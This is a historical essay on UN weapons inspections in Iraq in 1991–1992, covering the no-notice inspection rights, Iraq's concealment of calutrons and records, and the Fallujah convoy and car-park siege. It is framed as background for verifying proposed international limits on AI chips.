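# Surprise inspections and organised concealment in Iraq, 1991–1998, and what they imply for inspecting AI hardware and digital records

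## April–May 1991: the right to inspect anywhere without notice

From 1991 to 1998, international inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, with the right to enter any site in the country without notice. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN created for the purpose, inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, inspected the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. Iraq formally agreed to these inspections, but its security units hid, moved and destroyed weapons, equipment and papers ahead of the inspectors, and for seven years each side adapted to the other. Inspectors enforcing proposed international limits on artificial intelligence could face similar concealment. They would be looking for AI chips, the processors that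 developers use to train and run large AI models, and for digital records. A government can move the chips by truck and erase or copy the records in minutes.

### The ceasefire terms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council responded with a trade embargo, and early in 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in a 43-day war. The Council set the terms for a permanent ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which passed on 3 April by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to give up, under international supervision, all its chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the laboratories, factories and parts that went with them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand any material usable in them to the IAEA. Within fifteen days it had to declare the location, amount and type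 of all these items.

The resolution also allowed UNSCOM to designate locations beyond those Iraq had declared, both for its own inspections and for the IAEA's, so Iraq could not exempt a building from inspection by leaving it off the list.

The Council used the embargo to press Iraq to comply. Food and medicine were exempt, but the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would lapse only once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The drafters seem to have expected this to go quickly, since they allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and another 45 to form the commission and take possession of the weapons. Many Council members and inspectors assumed the job would take perhaps a year, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the UN body that succeeded UNSCOM.

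Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, accepted the resolution on 6 April in a four-and-a-half-page letter that also strongly criticised it, *War in Persian Gulf area ends; Iraq accepts UN cease-fire* (1991) reported. In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq admitted having some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having any biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The denial was false. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, by the former UNSCOM inspector Tucker (1996), reports that Iraq later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at a single plant.

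UNSCOM meanwhile had to develop its own inspection methods. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) points out that no international inspection system existed in 1991 for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. The headquarters in New York, under the Swedish chairman Rolf Ekeus and his American deputy Robert Gallucci, began with no more than a dozen officers and experts. They borrowed what they could from IAEA practice, from UN missions that had investigated chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, and from mock inspections that some governments had run while negotiating a chemical weapons treaty.

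### What the letters of May 1991 allowed

Resolution 687 demanded "urgent, on-site inspection" without specifying what inspectors could do when they arrived. UN officials set out these powers in a letter of 6 May from the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to the Iraqi foreign minister. Iraq at first rejected the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty. Tucker writes that it accepted them only after heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. The written reply is dated 17 May, but UNSCOM counted the agreement as in force from 14 May, possibly because the letters were to take effect when the first UNSCOM personnel reached Iraq.

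The exchange of letters, as the United Nations (1991) published it, gave the inspectors the right to:

- enter and leave Iraq without delay, and move around inside it "without advance notice";
- enter any site or facility, above or below ground, and inspect any number of them at once;
- designate any site whatsoever for inspection or monitoring, whether or not Iraq had declared it;
- request, examine and copy any record or data;
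- examine, keep, move or photograph any relevant item;
- interview people;
- take photographs from the ground or the air;
- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis;
- install monitoring equipment;
- communicate freely by radio, satellite or telephone.

The letters set no minimum notice period. UNSCOM or the IAEA had to tell Iraq that an inspection was starting, which site it concerned, who led the team and roughly how many people would take part, but nothing in the letters prevented them from doing this at the gate.

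The letters did not mention a power to freeze a site, which means stopping anyone from leaving or carrying anything out during a search. Inspectors needed this power, and in practice they gave such orders. The Council's resolution of November 2002 included an explicit right to freeze sites, according to a summary by USINFO (2002), a US government news service. The letters also said that Iraq would supply escorts if UNSCOM asked for them. By the mid-1990s, however, Iraqi officials whom the inspectors called minders came along on every visit and videotaped the interviews, which made plant workers unwilling to talk.

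After a first summer of obstruction the Council tightened the terms. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)* (1991), which passed unanimously on 15 August, contained nine demands. Several repeated what Iraq had already promised, among them respect for the inspectors' privileges and immunities. Others were new or much sharper:

- Iraq had to give a "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes, and answer questions promptly and in full.
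- Access had to be immediate and unconditional, and it now expressly covered vehicles as well as buildings, equipment and records.
- Iraq had to stop concealing, moving or destroying anything connected with the banned programmes.
- UNSCOM and the IAEA could fly aeroplanes and helicopters anywhere over Iraq.
- All nuclear activity had to stop, apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

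From August, the third demand made moving banned equipment a violation in itself, whereas under the May letters a team that found an empty shed had found nothing. Someone still had to prove what a truck leaving the shed had carried. Iraq did not accept the new resolution immediately. On 6 September it blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters, and the Council recognised its acceptance as unconditional only on 24 September, as UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* shows.

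### How a no-notice inspection worked

Tucker describes the routine that UNSCOM had settled into by 1996, but the first teams improvised. In the summer of 1991 they mostly inspected sites that Iraq had declared, where their job was to count weapons and prepare them for destruction. Until August they flew in on a leased Romanian airliner that Tucker calls "barely airworthy".

An inspection began in New York, where UNSCOM's analysts chose the targets and planned the mission in detail. The team, which ranged from three people to more than fifty, then gathered in Manama, Bahrain, for training and further planning. Most members were specialists on loan from their governments for about two weeks, including weapons scientists, interpreters, a photographer and an operations officer. Some member states had set up a secure facility in Bahrain to brief outgoing teams at a safe distance from Iraqi surveillance.

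A military transport took the team to Habbaniyah air base, about 70 kilometres west of Baghdad, and a bus took it into the city. The chief inspector visited the National Monitoring Directorate, Iraq's official liaison body, to present credentials and explain the purpose of the mission, but did not say where the team would inspect. Before inspecting a suspect site, the team studied a detailed map that analysts had drawn from aerial photographs. It then set out by road or helicopter on a roundabout route so that the minders travelling with it would not know the destination until the last moment.

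On arrival, the inspectors typically told the workers to stay until the search was over. Helicopters hovered over the perimeter to watch for anyone carrying out equipment or papers. The team walked through the buildings, questioned staff and, at chemical or biological plants, took samples for a UN laboratory in Baghdad. When the mission ended, the team flew back to Bahrain, wrote its report and disbanded.

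Every step between choosing a target and arriving at the gate was meant to keep the target secret for a few days, but it could still leak in ways that no legal right could prevent. Distance was the biggest problem. Inspectors needed helicopters to reach sites far from Baghdad, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences so that the helicopters could fly safely. Teams responded by reserving a large block of airspace instead of naming a destination. That helped, but an official who knew of one secret plant inside the block could still infer the target and spend the night clearing it. Minders could also delay a convoy by citing bad weather or transport problems.

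### Knowing where to go

Iraq contained many thousands of buildings, warehouses, bunkers and underground installations, and the inspectors never entered most of them. Tucker judges that an "anywhere, anytime" system works only if the inspectors know where to go. Searching at random would have required a far larger presence than the UN could provide, so the usefulness of the right of entry depended on the quality of the tips inspectors received.

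Iraq's own declarations were the first source, and they were useful even when false. UNSCOM sent copies to about 60 governments for comment, and some supplied intelligence on suspect sites that Iraq had left out. Analysts also looked for gaps in the declarations. Iraq claimed early on that only ten scientists had worked on its biological programme, which it described as defensive research. The list included senior staff and technicians but hardly any managers between them, so UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was hiding names, and the eventual count was more than 150.

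A few governments supplied UNSCOM with satellite photographs. Because the resolution of the pictures was secret, only the chairman's office and the chief inspectors could see them, and UNSCOM could not keep copies. Pictures of the right place were not always available in time. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, which flew regular surveys from a base in Saudi Arabia from September 1991. This arrangement was better because UNSCOM picked the locations and kept the film. But UNSCOM had to tell the US government before each flight what it wanted to photograph, so the United States always had a good idea of where the inspectors were looking. UNMOVIC's review acknowledges that such close cooperation left a strong impression that UNSCOM was under American influence.

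Photographs could also mislead. Iraqi engineers had built Tarmiya, a large uranium enrichment plant, without a security fence and had buried its power cable, which ran from a substation several kilometres away. Analysts studying overhead photographs saw nothing of strategic importance. Iraq knew roughly what American satellites could see because Washington had shared imagery with Baghdad during the Iran–Iraq war.

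Human sources sometimes provided information that analysts could not get from images. In June 1991 US analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects that they could not interpret. A human source gave an IAEA team information that helped identify them as parts of calutrons, electromagnetic machines that separate isotopes and can enrich uranium for a bomb. The method dated from the 1940s, and hardly anyone in the West was looking for it. Defectors supplied other leads.

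Foreign suppliers' sales records provided another check, because Iraq did not control them. UNSCOM learned from them that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of bacterial growth medium in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials said the rest had gone to four regional clinics that had all burned down in riots after the war. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such medium a year, and the imports had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals buy packets of a kilogram or less. Comparing imports with known use and remaining stocks is called a material balance. Here it showed that some of the medium was missing, but not where it was.

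By 1996 a unit at UNSCOM's headquarters was combining all these sources and choosing most of the targets for no-notice inspections itself, so UNSCOM depended less on governments to tell it where to look.

### A system for a defeated country

Iraq had little power to negotiate these rules. It had lost a war, it could not sell its oil, and the states that had defeated it were prepared to bomb it again. The Council also decided that Iraq should pay for the inspections, but Iraq refused until 1996 to sell oil on the UN's terms. UNSCOM therefore relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments, and had spent close to $120 million by October 1996.

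Tucker admired what UNSCOM achieved but thought its system far more intrusive than anything states could agree on by negotiation. UNMOVIC's review describes the power to go anywhere at any time as an enforcement measure that is unlikely to serve as a blueprint. It adds that even limited success would have been in doubt without military, political and economic pressure.

After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, questioned Saddam Hussein and his senior officials. It concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that getting the sanctions lifted had been his primary goal from 1991 onwards. He also wanted to preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild the weapons later, so he had reasons both to let inspectors in and to mislead them. The sanctions clause made misleading them damaging to Iraq in a way that its drafters may not have foreseen. Iraq could regain its oil trade only by convincing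 the Council that nothing remained, and each false declaration that UNSCOM exposed made later declarations harder to believe, including any that were true.

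## June–July 1991: the truck chase at Fallujah and the secret destruction of weapons

Iraq kept up its denial of a secret nuclear programme for less than three months. On 18 April 1991 it told the UN that it had nothing nuclear to declare. The IAEA queried this, and on 27 April Iraq produced a list of nuclear materials and buildings, most of them at its known research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes a large uranium enrichment effort that the list left out. Much of that effort depended on calutrons, which Iraq spent May and June moving so that inspectors would not find them.

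### Why calutrons were hard to hide

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than one per cent of the lighter uranium-235 that a bomb needs. A calutron separates the two by giving uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerating them into a beam and bending the beam with a magnet. The heavier atoms follow a wider curve, so the two kinds land in separate collecting pockets.

The radius of the curve is r = √(2mV/q) / B, where m is the mass of the atom, q its charge, V the accelerating voltage and B the strength of the field. The two masses differ by 1.3 per cent, so the radii differ by about 0.6 per cent. At a radius of one metre, the two beams are little more than a centimetre apart after half a turn. The magnets are so big because in a much smaller machine the beams would be too close to collect separately.

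A bomb programme also needs many calutrons. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) used an estimate of one gram of highly enriched uranium per machine per day, and a bomb takes many kilograms. The main hall at Tarmiya, the unfenced plant that satellite analysts had overlooked, had room for about a hundred calutrons. It had two 25-tonne cranes, two 10-tonne cranes and a power supply of more than 100 megawatts.

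Iraq could remove the machines from such buildings only on heavy lorries, and the cranes and wiring stayed behind. On 24 June inspectors visited Al Hamath, a pair of tall workshops just outside Tuwaitha. An Iraqi officer told them it was a truck repair depot, and the Iraqis later called it a machine shop. The war had not damaged either building, yet the Iraqis had stripped both to the walls and taken up parts of the concrete floor. One of the overhead cranes was still strongly magnetised, and the team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

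### May 1991: the burial at Tuwaitha

The IAEA's first team, 34 people from 20 countries, inspected Tuwaitha in mid-May. Bombing had wrecked much of the centre, and Iraqi crews had then cleared the ruins. Records were missing from almost every building. One physics laboratory had a 7.4-megawatt power supply, apparently far more than its declared work required. When inspectors returned in June, Iraq had levelled this laboratory and a chemical engineering building with what the IAEA called inexplicable care. The levelling made it much harder to establish what had gone on in the two buildings, but it also showed inspectors that these were the ones that mattered most.

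David Kay, an American IAEA official who led part of the June mission, described more of these methods to the US Senate that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*, he said Iraqis had bulldozed buildings that had not been bombed, poured epoxy paint over surfaces to defeat sampling and filed the serial numbers off equipment. He also said the inspectors could not have operated without allied intelligence.

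The best early example of that help came partly by luck. Kay described it from memory nine years later in a UN oral history, *Interview with David Kay*, by Kay and Sutterlin (2000), so the details are less reliable than those in the reports written in 1991. Just before the May team arrived, American satellites photographed Iraqis burying a large amount of material beside Tuwaitha. Analysts assumed that the Iraqis were clearing up after the bombing and did not tell the inspectors. As the team was boarding its plane to leave, new pictures showed the Iraqis digging the material up and moving it. The analyst looking at these pictures recognised the objects' odd shapes. He had seen the same shapes during the war, when he happened to study a bombed site that was not then thought to be nuclear.

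By early June, US intelligence knew that Iraq had hidden something from the inspectors and roughly where it had gone, but could not identify it from the pictures alone. Informants helped to identify it, including the source who explained the saucer-shaped magnets and, as the US delegate told the Security Council, a former Iraqi nuclear official.

### 22–26 June: Abu Ghraib

The second team reached Baghdad on 22 June under Maurizio Zifferero, the Italian head of the IAEA's Iraq group, with Kay as one of his deputies. The inspectors wanted to show the Iraqis the satellite photographs and ask to see the objects in them, but Washington refused. The Iraqis therefore did not know how much the Americans had seen. At a late-night meeting they answered, as Kay had expected, that they did not know what the team was talking about and could not help unless it showed them.

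The team also told Iraq in advance where it was going. The letters of May set no minimum notice, but Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had told his inspectors to name each site at least 24 hours ahead, and 48 if possible. The IAEA had always worked this way. Its ordinary inspections checked nuclear material that governments had declared, and did not rely on surprise. In Iraq, the rule gave the government at least a day to load trucks. Kay soon decided that a team that named its target the day before was unlikely to find anything, because Iraq would move what it could and refuse entry where it could not.

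The target was a group of army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. On 23 June the escorts drove the inspectors to a different place and insisted it was the right one. The inspectors had a satellite navigation receiver, still rare in 1991, and could prove it was not. Guards then refused to let them into the barracks, and refused again on 25 June.

During these days Iraq moved the equipment to a camp across the road. Inspectors waiting at the camp gate could hear the work. Kay and two colleagues drove a Land Rover round the perimeter, climbed onto its roof and photographed the yard over a line of bamboo. They then talked their way into a neighbouring air-defence school and photographed the yard again from a rooftop for about ten minutes, until security men made them leave. The US delegate said the inspectors at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment in.

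Iraq opened the site at seven in the morning on 26 June, but the equipment was gone by then. The Security Council met that evening. According to the Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), Iraq's ambassador said in its defence that the team had come during the Feast of the Sacrifice, when officials were on holiday, that the war had destroyed the telephone system, and that the officer at the gate had no instructions to admit anyone. He argued that if Iraq had wanted to remove banned items, it would not have waited more than 80 days after the resolution passed.

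Some of this was plausible. Bombing had damaged Iraq's communications, and an Iraqi officer who admitted foreigners to a base without orders would have been taking a serious risk. But the British delegate pointed out that the holiday had not slowed the crews removing the equipment. Iraq also had not waited 80 days, since it had buried some of the material before the May inspection.

### 28 June: the convoy at Fallujah

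Blix recalled Zifferero and part of the team on 26 June and left Kay in charge with five or six people, by his account. US intelligence had lost track of the cargo and found it again several times, and now placed it at a base near Fallujah, further along the road the team had been using.

The inspectors assumed their hotel rooms were bugged, so they discussed what to do while walking beside noisy streets. Some wanted an unannounced inspection at once, and others wanted to give up and leave. Kay chose a compromise. When the Iraqis asked for the next day's destination, he said the team would be going "toward" a base it had already visited, counting on them to hear this as "to".

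On the morning of 28 June the convoy set out with Iraqi escort cars in front and behind. After the last roadblock Kay's driver pulled ahead of the escorts, who forced him to stop. Kay agreed to follow them. The escorts did not know where he was going, so they drove past the base. His driver then turned across the central reservation and reached the gate before the escorts and the rest of the team.

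The base commander refused to let them in, but he offered to let them watch from a water tower inside the fence. Kay believed that the security services had put the cargo there without telling the commander. Three inspectors climbed the tower with video cameras. Ninety seconds into their recording, dust began to rise behind the base. Tank transporters were leaving with the calutron magnets through a small emergency exit. The exit did not show up in the satellite pictures, and American analysts had assured Kay that the base had no back gate.

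Kay had ordered that nothing move until the inspection was over, but the Iraqis ignored him. He sent three people around the outside to photograph the convoy, which he estimated at more than 85 vehicles. Iraqi soldiers fired small arms into the air as the inspectors tried to take photographs, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991). Kay called Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, on a satellite telephone.

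The Iraqis did not let the inspectors search the base that day, and the convoy drove away. But several inspectors had seen and photographed coils, magnet poles and vacuum chambers, all parts of a calutron. The UN owned these photographs and could show them to anyone. The inspectors were able to take them because Iraq learned of the visit only when Kay reached the gate, and so had to move dozens of loaded vehicles in daylight with inspectors watching. With a day's notice, the trucks would have left overnight, as they had at Abu Ghraib.

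### From denial to admission, 30 June–7 July

The Security Council condemned Iraq's conduct and sent Ekeus, Blix and a UN under-secretary-general, Yasushi Akashi, to Baghdad from 30 June to 3 July. Their report, which Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) passed on in *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991, adressée au Président du Conseil*, describes further evasion. Iraq invited the inspectors to look at equipment at Fallujah, but it was not the equipment they had seen on 28 June. It then took them to a site where it had destroyed some items, the largest of which were research equipment of no use for making bomb material. The chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission denied that the commission had ever had a programme to enrich uranium. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, added that Iraq had only one nuclear programme.

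The Iraqis also complained about short notice. The mission answered that inspectors would always give suitable notice but could inspect movable objects with little or none. After the convoy incident, Iraq promised to let inspectors stop and search vehicles on the road, which addressed the gap that the incident had exposed.

While Aziz was denying the programme, he was also helping to decide what to do about it. Iraq admitted in 1996 that it had formed a High Level Committee on 30 June 1991, with Aziz as chairman, to deal with the weapons and materials it had kept back. The admission appears in *Iraq Concealment* (2008), an UNSCOM account published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. On 7 July the committee decided to declare the nuclear programme, and Iraq sent the declaration the same day.

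Iraq now said that it had explored four ways of enriching uranium and had done substantial work on the calutron method. Inspectors spent much of July recovering and listing calutron parts that the army had scattered and partly destroyed. The declaration was still incomplete. Later that month Iraq handed over a further list of undeclared nuclear material, and inspectors identified a large factory for making gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. Even so, the convoy had ended Iraq's general denial within nine days. The Iraq Survey Group later reached a similar view in findings reproduced in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*, which state that Saddam at first chose to hide the whole nuclear programme and that aggressive inspections forced him to admit it.

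Iraq had decided to hide its nuclear weapons work by the first days of the ceasefire. In 1995 UNSCOM recovered a document dated 4 April 1991, the day after Resolution 687 passed and two days before Iraq accepted it. The document relayed instructions from a "high-level Committee" on how Al Atheer, a plant for designing and building a nuclear weapon, should conceal its real work. UNSCOM valued the reference to a committee because by 1995 Iraq was blaming the concealment on one man. The document does not establish that this was the committee Aziz chaired from 30 June, which by Iraq's account did not yet exist in April.

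### The secret destruction of July 1991

The committee also had to deal with weapons that Iraq had not declared. In its April declarations, Iraq had understated its missiles and chemical weapons and denied having a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's first missile inspection began on 30 June, the day the committee was formed. Handing over the undeclared weapons, as Resolution 687 required, would have meant admitting that the declarations were false.

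Iraq instead destroyed undeclared weapons and equipment in July without telling the UN. UNSCOM understood that the same committee made this decision. Inspectors had already photographed the calutrons, so Iraq could no longer deny having them. But nobody had photographed the undeclared missiles, and Iraq probably reasoned that if they disappeared, later inspections would find only what it had declared.

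Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992. It said it had kept no documents because the operation was secret, and it asked UNSCOM to accept its word for what it had destroyed.

This left a hole in the material balance, which in its simplest form is:

remaining = made or imported − used − destroyed

Suppose a state imported 100 missile engines and can show that it used 60. If inspectors watch it blow up 40, they know that none remain. If it reports afterwards that it blew up 40 in secret, the figures still add up, but inspectors have only the state's word for the 40. A state that had destroyed 25 and hidden 15 would submit the same figures. Digging up wreckage can help, but it gives only a minimum count. If inspectors identify parts of 30 engines, the other ten may be in pieces too small to count, or they may be hidden intact.

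Iraq had held some things back. UNSCOM later learned that an officer had hidden missile-production equipment at his villa instead of destroying it. UNSCOM also could not explain why more than 100 vehicles had gathered at a supposed destruction site that July. Such cases showed that the 1992 account was false in places, but not how much was missing.

UNSCOM nevertheless came close to accepting Iraq's account. By June 1995 it was considering closing its missile and chemical weapons investigations and moving to long-term monitoring, although much of the balance remained unverifiable. Then a senior defector exposed how much Iraq had concealed, and Iraq handed over 150 boxes of papers after years of saying it had none. Iraq still said that no records of the July destruction existed, but UNSCOM now had good reason to doubt this.

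Iraq's main claim turned out to be largely true. The Iraq Survey Group judged in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Iraq's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". UNSCOM could not establish this at the time. It asked repeatedly for the orders behind the destruction and the minutes of the High Level Committee, and Iraq replied that they did not exist. That answer was honest if the orders had been spoken or someone had burned the papers, but Iraq would have given the same answer if it still had weapons to protect.

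## September 1991 and July 1992: the car-park siege and the Agriculture Ministry standoff

By September 1991 Iraq had admitted trying to enrich uranium but still denied that it was developing a nuclear weapon. The calutrons photographed at Fallujah could not settle the matter, because inspectors could not tell from the machines what the uranium was for. They therefore looked for the programme's paperwork and found it that month. When the inspectors refused to give it back, Iraqi guards held them in a Baghdad car park for four days. In July 1992 another team tried to search the Agriculture Ministry for missile documents, and Iraq kept the inspectors out for 17 days.

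### Choosing the buildings

A satellite can follow a convoy of tank transporters but cannot show which basement holds a box of files, so the inspectors needed someone who had been inside. During the siege, a senior Pentagon official told reporters that a recent defector had identified both the office building and the room, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, was more guarded when he described the mission in late 2002 to The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, saying only that the US government had given him sensitive information about a site.

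Gallucci believed that a team needed some people who knew how weapons are put together and others who could operate in extreme heat among hostile officials, as he explained in the oral history *Robert Gallucci* (Gallucci and Sutterlin, 1998). For this mission he also brought in experts on searching buildings. He assembled most of the team in Washington and added a few people from the IAEA. That spring, US Defense Department officials had told him that disarming Iraq was now a job for other countries, but by September 27 of the 44 inspectors were American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington*. Gallucci later spoke of himself and 40 others, which is probably a round number.

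The team staged mock inspections in Bahrain with video cameras and two sets of radios. The inspectors expected Iraq to listen to one set and kept the other, which was secure, for important messages. David Kay of the IAEA, the chief inspector, led the team with Gallucci. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991) lists the mission as the IAEA's sixth in Iraq, from 22 to 30 September.

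### 23 September: papers found and lost

The inspectors told their hosts that they would inspect a site the next day but did not say which one. In June, Blix's rule had required Kay to name each site at least 24 hours ahead. This time the team set out before dawn, while the building's staff were still at home.

Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, protested against the inspectors' conduct in a letter that appears in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991). He wrote that the team had started two hours before the scheduled time, that some inspectors had climbed the walls before the Iraqi escort arrived, and that they had broken down doors and forced locks. This early, forced entry gave the staff no chance to carry anything away.

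Bombing had knocked out entire walls of the building. Inspectors with video cameras covered the exits while the others searched for hours without success. In mid-morning Gallucci heard over the secure radio that they had found what they were looking for. Colleagues brought a chest up from the basement and opened it in the car park. Some of the papers were marked "Top Secret". Most of the writing was in Arabic, but Gallucci had seen enough weapon designs to recognise the drawings and charts.

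He expected the Iraqis to try to take the papers back, so during the day he had some of the most incriminating ones removed from the car park. He has never revealed how. That evening Iraqi officials pushed the inspectors aside and took the documents the team had collected. They woke the inspectors in the middle of the night to return the documents, with significant portions missing.

### 24–28 September: the car park

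On 24 September the team searched a second building. The Los Angeles Times places the siege at the headquarters of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission in central Baghdad, while Tucker calls the site the Nuclear Design Center. The inspectors again found incriminating documents. As they were finishing, they saw the men who had robbed them the day before coming towards them.

Kay and Gallucci told the inspectors to hide the papers inside their clothes, so the Iraqis could recover the papers only by stripping several dozen foreign officials in public. The Iraqis chose not to do this and instead refused to let the inspectors leave the car park.

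The Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight* described the team settling into six cars and a bus. They had plenty of food and bottled water because inspectors carried supplies on every mission. Gallucci slept on the roof of a vehicle. Each day an Iraqi official asked whether the inspectors wanted to leave, and they said yes, but only with the documents. Kay gave live interviews to CNN by satellite telephone.

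Iraq was also refusing to let UN inspectors fly their own helicopters, and President George H. W. Bush was considering sending American combat troops to accompany the inspectors. Gallucci thought the threat of renewed war was real. On 27 September the foreign ministers of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union and China, jointly condemned Iraq's obstruction. Shortly before one in the morning on 28 September, Baghdad time, the guards withdrew. Under the terms reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*, the inspectors would keep everything but would inventory it and give Iraq photocopies of the documents and duplicates of the videotapes. The film would go to Bahrain for developing, and Iraq would get a list of what was on each roll. The team stayed in the car park until dawn because it did not want to carry the papers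 through Baghdad in the dark.

Accounts of the siege differ on how long it lasted and how much the team brought out. Gallucci remembered four days and five nights, but the dates span only four nights, and newspapers also reported four. When the inspectors reached Bahrain on 30 September, the Los Angeles Times reported that they had brought out 25,000 pages, over 700 rolls of film and 19 hours of video. Two and a half weeks later, in its coverage of Kay's Senate testimony, the same newspaper reported 45,000 pages from "two plants outside Baghdad". That location conflicts with every other account, so the higher page count may be unreliable too.

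### Protecting the evidence

On the first evening the inspectors had learned that they could lose documents after finding them, so they hid papers from the second set in their clothes and photographed them. Hiding the papers prevented Iraqi officials from simply grabbing a box and walking off with it, and the photographs provided a second copy. At 36 exposures a roll, 700 rolls would hold about 25,000 pictures, or roughly one for every page in the lower count, although some of the film must have been used for other things. Both the papers and the film remained at risk until they left the country, and the Iraqis could have ruined the undeveloped film by exposing it to light.

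The satellite telephone gave another kind of protection. Kay told Sutterlin in an interview that he set one up wherever he stopped, partly because the equipment was still rare enough to intimidate people. Once someone abroad had heard what the papers contained, Iraq could not make the contents secret again by seizing them. A description over the telephone was weaker evidence than a document, since it depended on the inspector's word. The telephone also let Kay describe his situation to television viewers while armed men stood around him, so Iraq could not use force against the team without the world quickly hearing about it.

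### What the papers proved

Kay said during the siege that the papers identified the senior people in the secret weapons programme, its technical goals, its progress and its sources of materials inside Iraq and abroad. IAEA spokesman David Kyd said the papers proved for the first time that Iraq had been researching triggers for nuclear weapons. A trigger has no use in making reactor fuel or medical isotopes, so this research was much harder to explain as civilian work than enriched uranium was.

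Iraq's enrichment work had already looked suspicious on its own. Gallucci pointed out that Iraq had tried almost every known enrichment method without having a single working power station that needed enriched uranium. But a government can always claim that it meant to build the power stations later, and Kay acknowledged that Iraq had once planned some. The papers were stronger evidence because they described what the programme was for.

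Within weeks, Iraqi officials conceded that Iraq had worked on designing and developing a nuclear weapon. They did so in a letter attached to the report on the IAEA's next inspection, which the United Nations published in November 1991. The IAEA valued the letter because it confirmed that the September documents were genuine. Its inspectors believed that Iraq had done calculations and experiments towards a basic weapon but did not yet have a workable design to produce. This assessment was more cautious than an October report in the Los Angeles Times that the programme had brought Iraq within a year of a crude bomb.

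That next team also visited several new sites that UNSCOM had designated. According to the United Nations text, Al-Hadre was the only one that the team could conclude Iraq might later have used for its weapons programme. Two searches for documents had revealed more about the bomb project than these visits did. The documents could also lead inspectors to people and foreign companies. Ekeus would give suppliers' names only to the governments concerned, because he did not want to damage firms that had sold Iraq harmless goods. American officials hoped to use the documents to prosecute companies that had broken export laws.

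The papers were therefore worth a confrontation to Iraq. Losing them would expose its staff and suppliers as well as its false declarations. Iraq could still start again, because, as Kay told the Senate, the scientists still had the knowledge in their heads.

### The calls to Washington

For the first two days in the car park, inspectors used the satellite telephone to brief the US State Department on the documents' contents. When UN officials in New York found out, they ordered the team to stop. On 30 September the UN hinted at the briefings, then suggested they might not have happened. UNSCOM's spokesman confirmed them late in the day. The Secretary-General's spokesman called such contacts "regrettable and improper", and Ekeus said they might be understandable in the circumstances but did not follow procedure. The UN later apologised officially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N.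 Inspectors’ Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*.

The inspectors had a good reason to get the documents' contents out of Baghdad, because the Iraqis had taken documents from them by force the night before. But they could have called UNSCOM in New York or the IAEA in Vienna instead of Washington. Kay normally sent a written report to both every evening, and an American official said during the siege that some information or copies had already reached the UN or the IAEA.

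Washington would probably have learned much of it anyway. Kay told Sutterlin that Ekeus had instructed him to brief intelligence officers at a secure building in Bahrain after his missions. Kay thought these briefings essential, because analysts who heard what inspectors had found could give the next team better leads. But under that arrangement UNSCOM decided when its inspectors talked to foreign governments, whereas in the car park American members of a UN team passed disputed papers to their own government before UNSCOM had agreed to it.

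### Iraq's case

Iraq complained about the team within a day of the siege starting. The United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991) accused it of exceeding its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. The foreign minister's letter of 2 October concentrated on Kay and accused him of working for American intelligence. Kay denied any association with the CIA.

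Hussein could now cite the UN's own admission. He also quoted Ekeus as saying that Washington had more confidential information about the documents than the UN did, and that it was disturbing that Washington was passing Kay's information to the press. This was his strongest argument, because Iraq had agreed to let an international body examine its secrets, and a government that had bombed it eight months earlier was reading them first.

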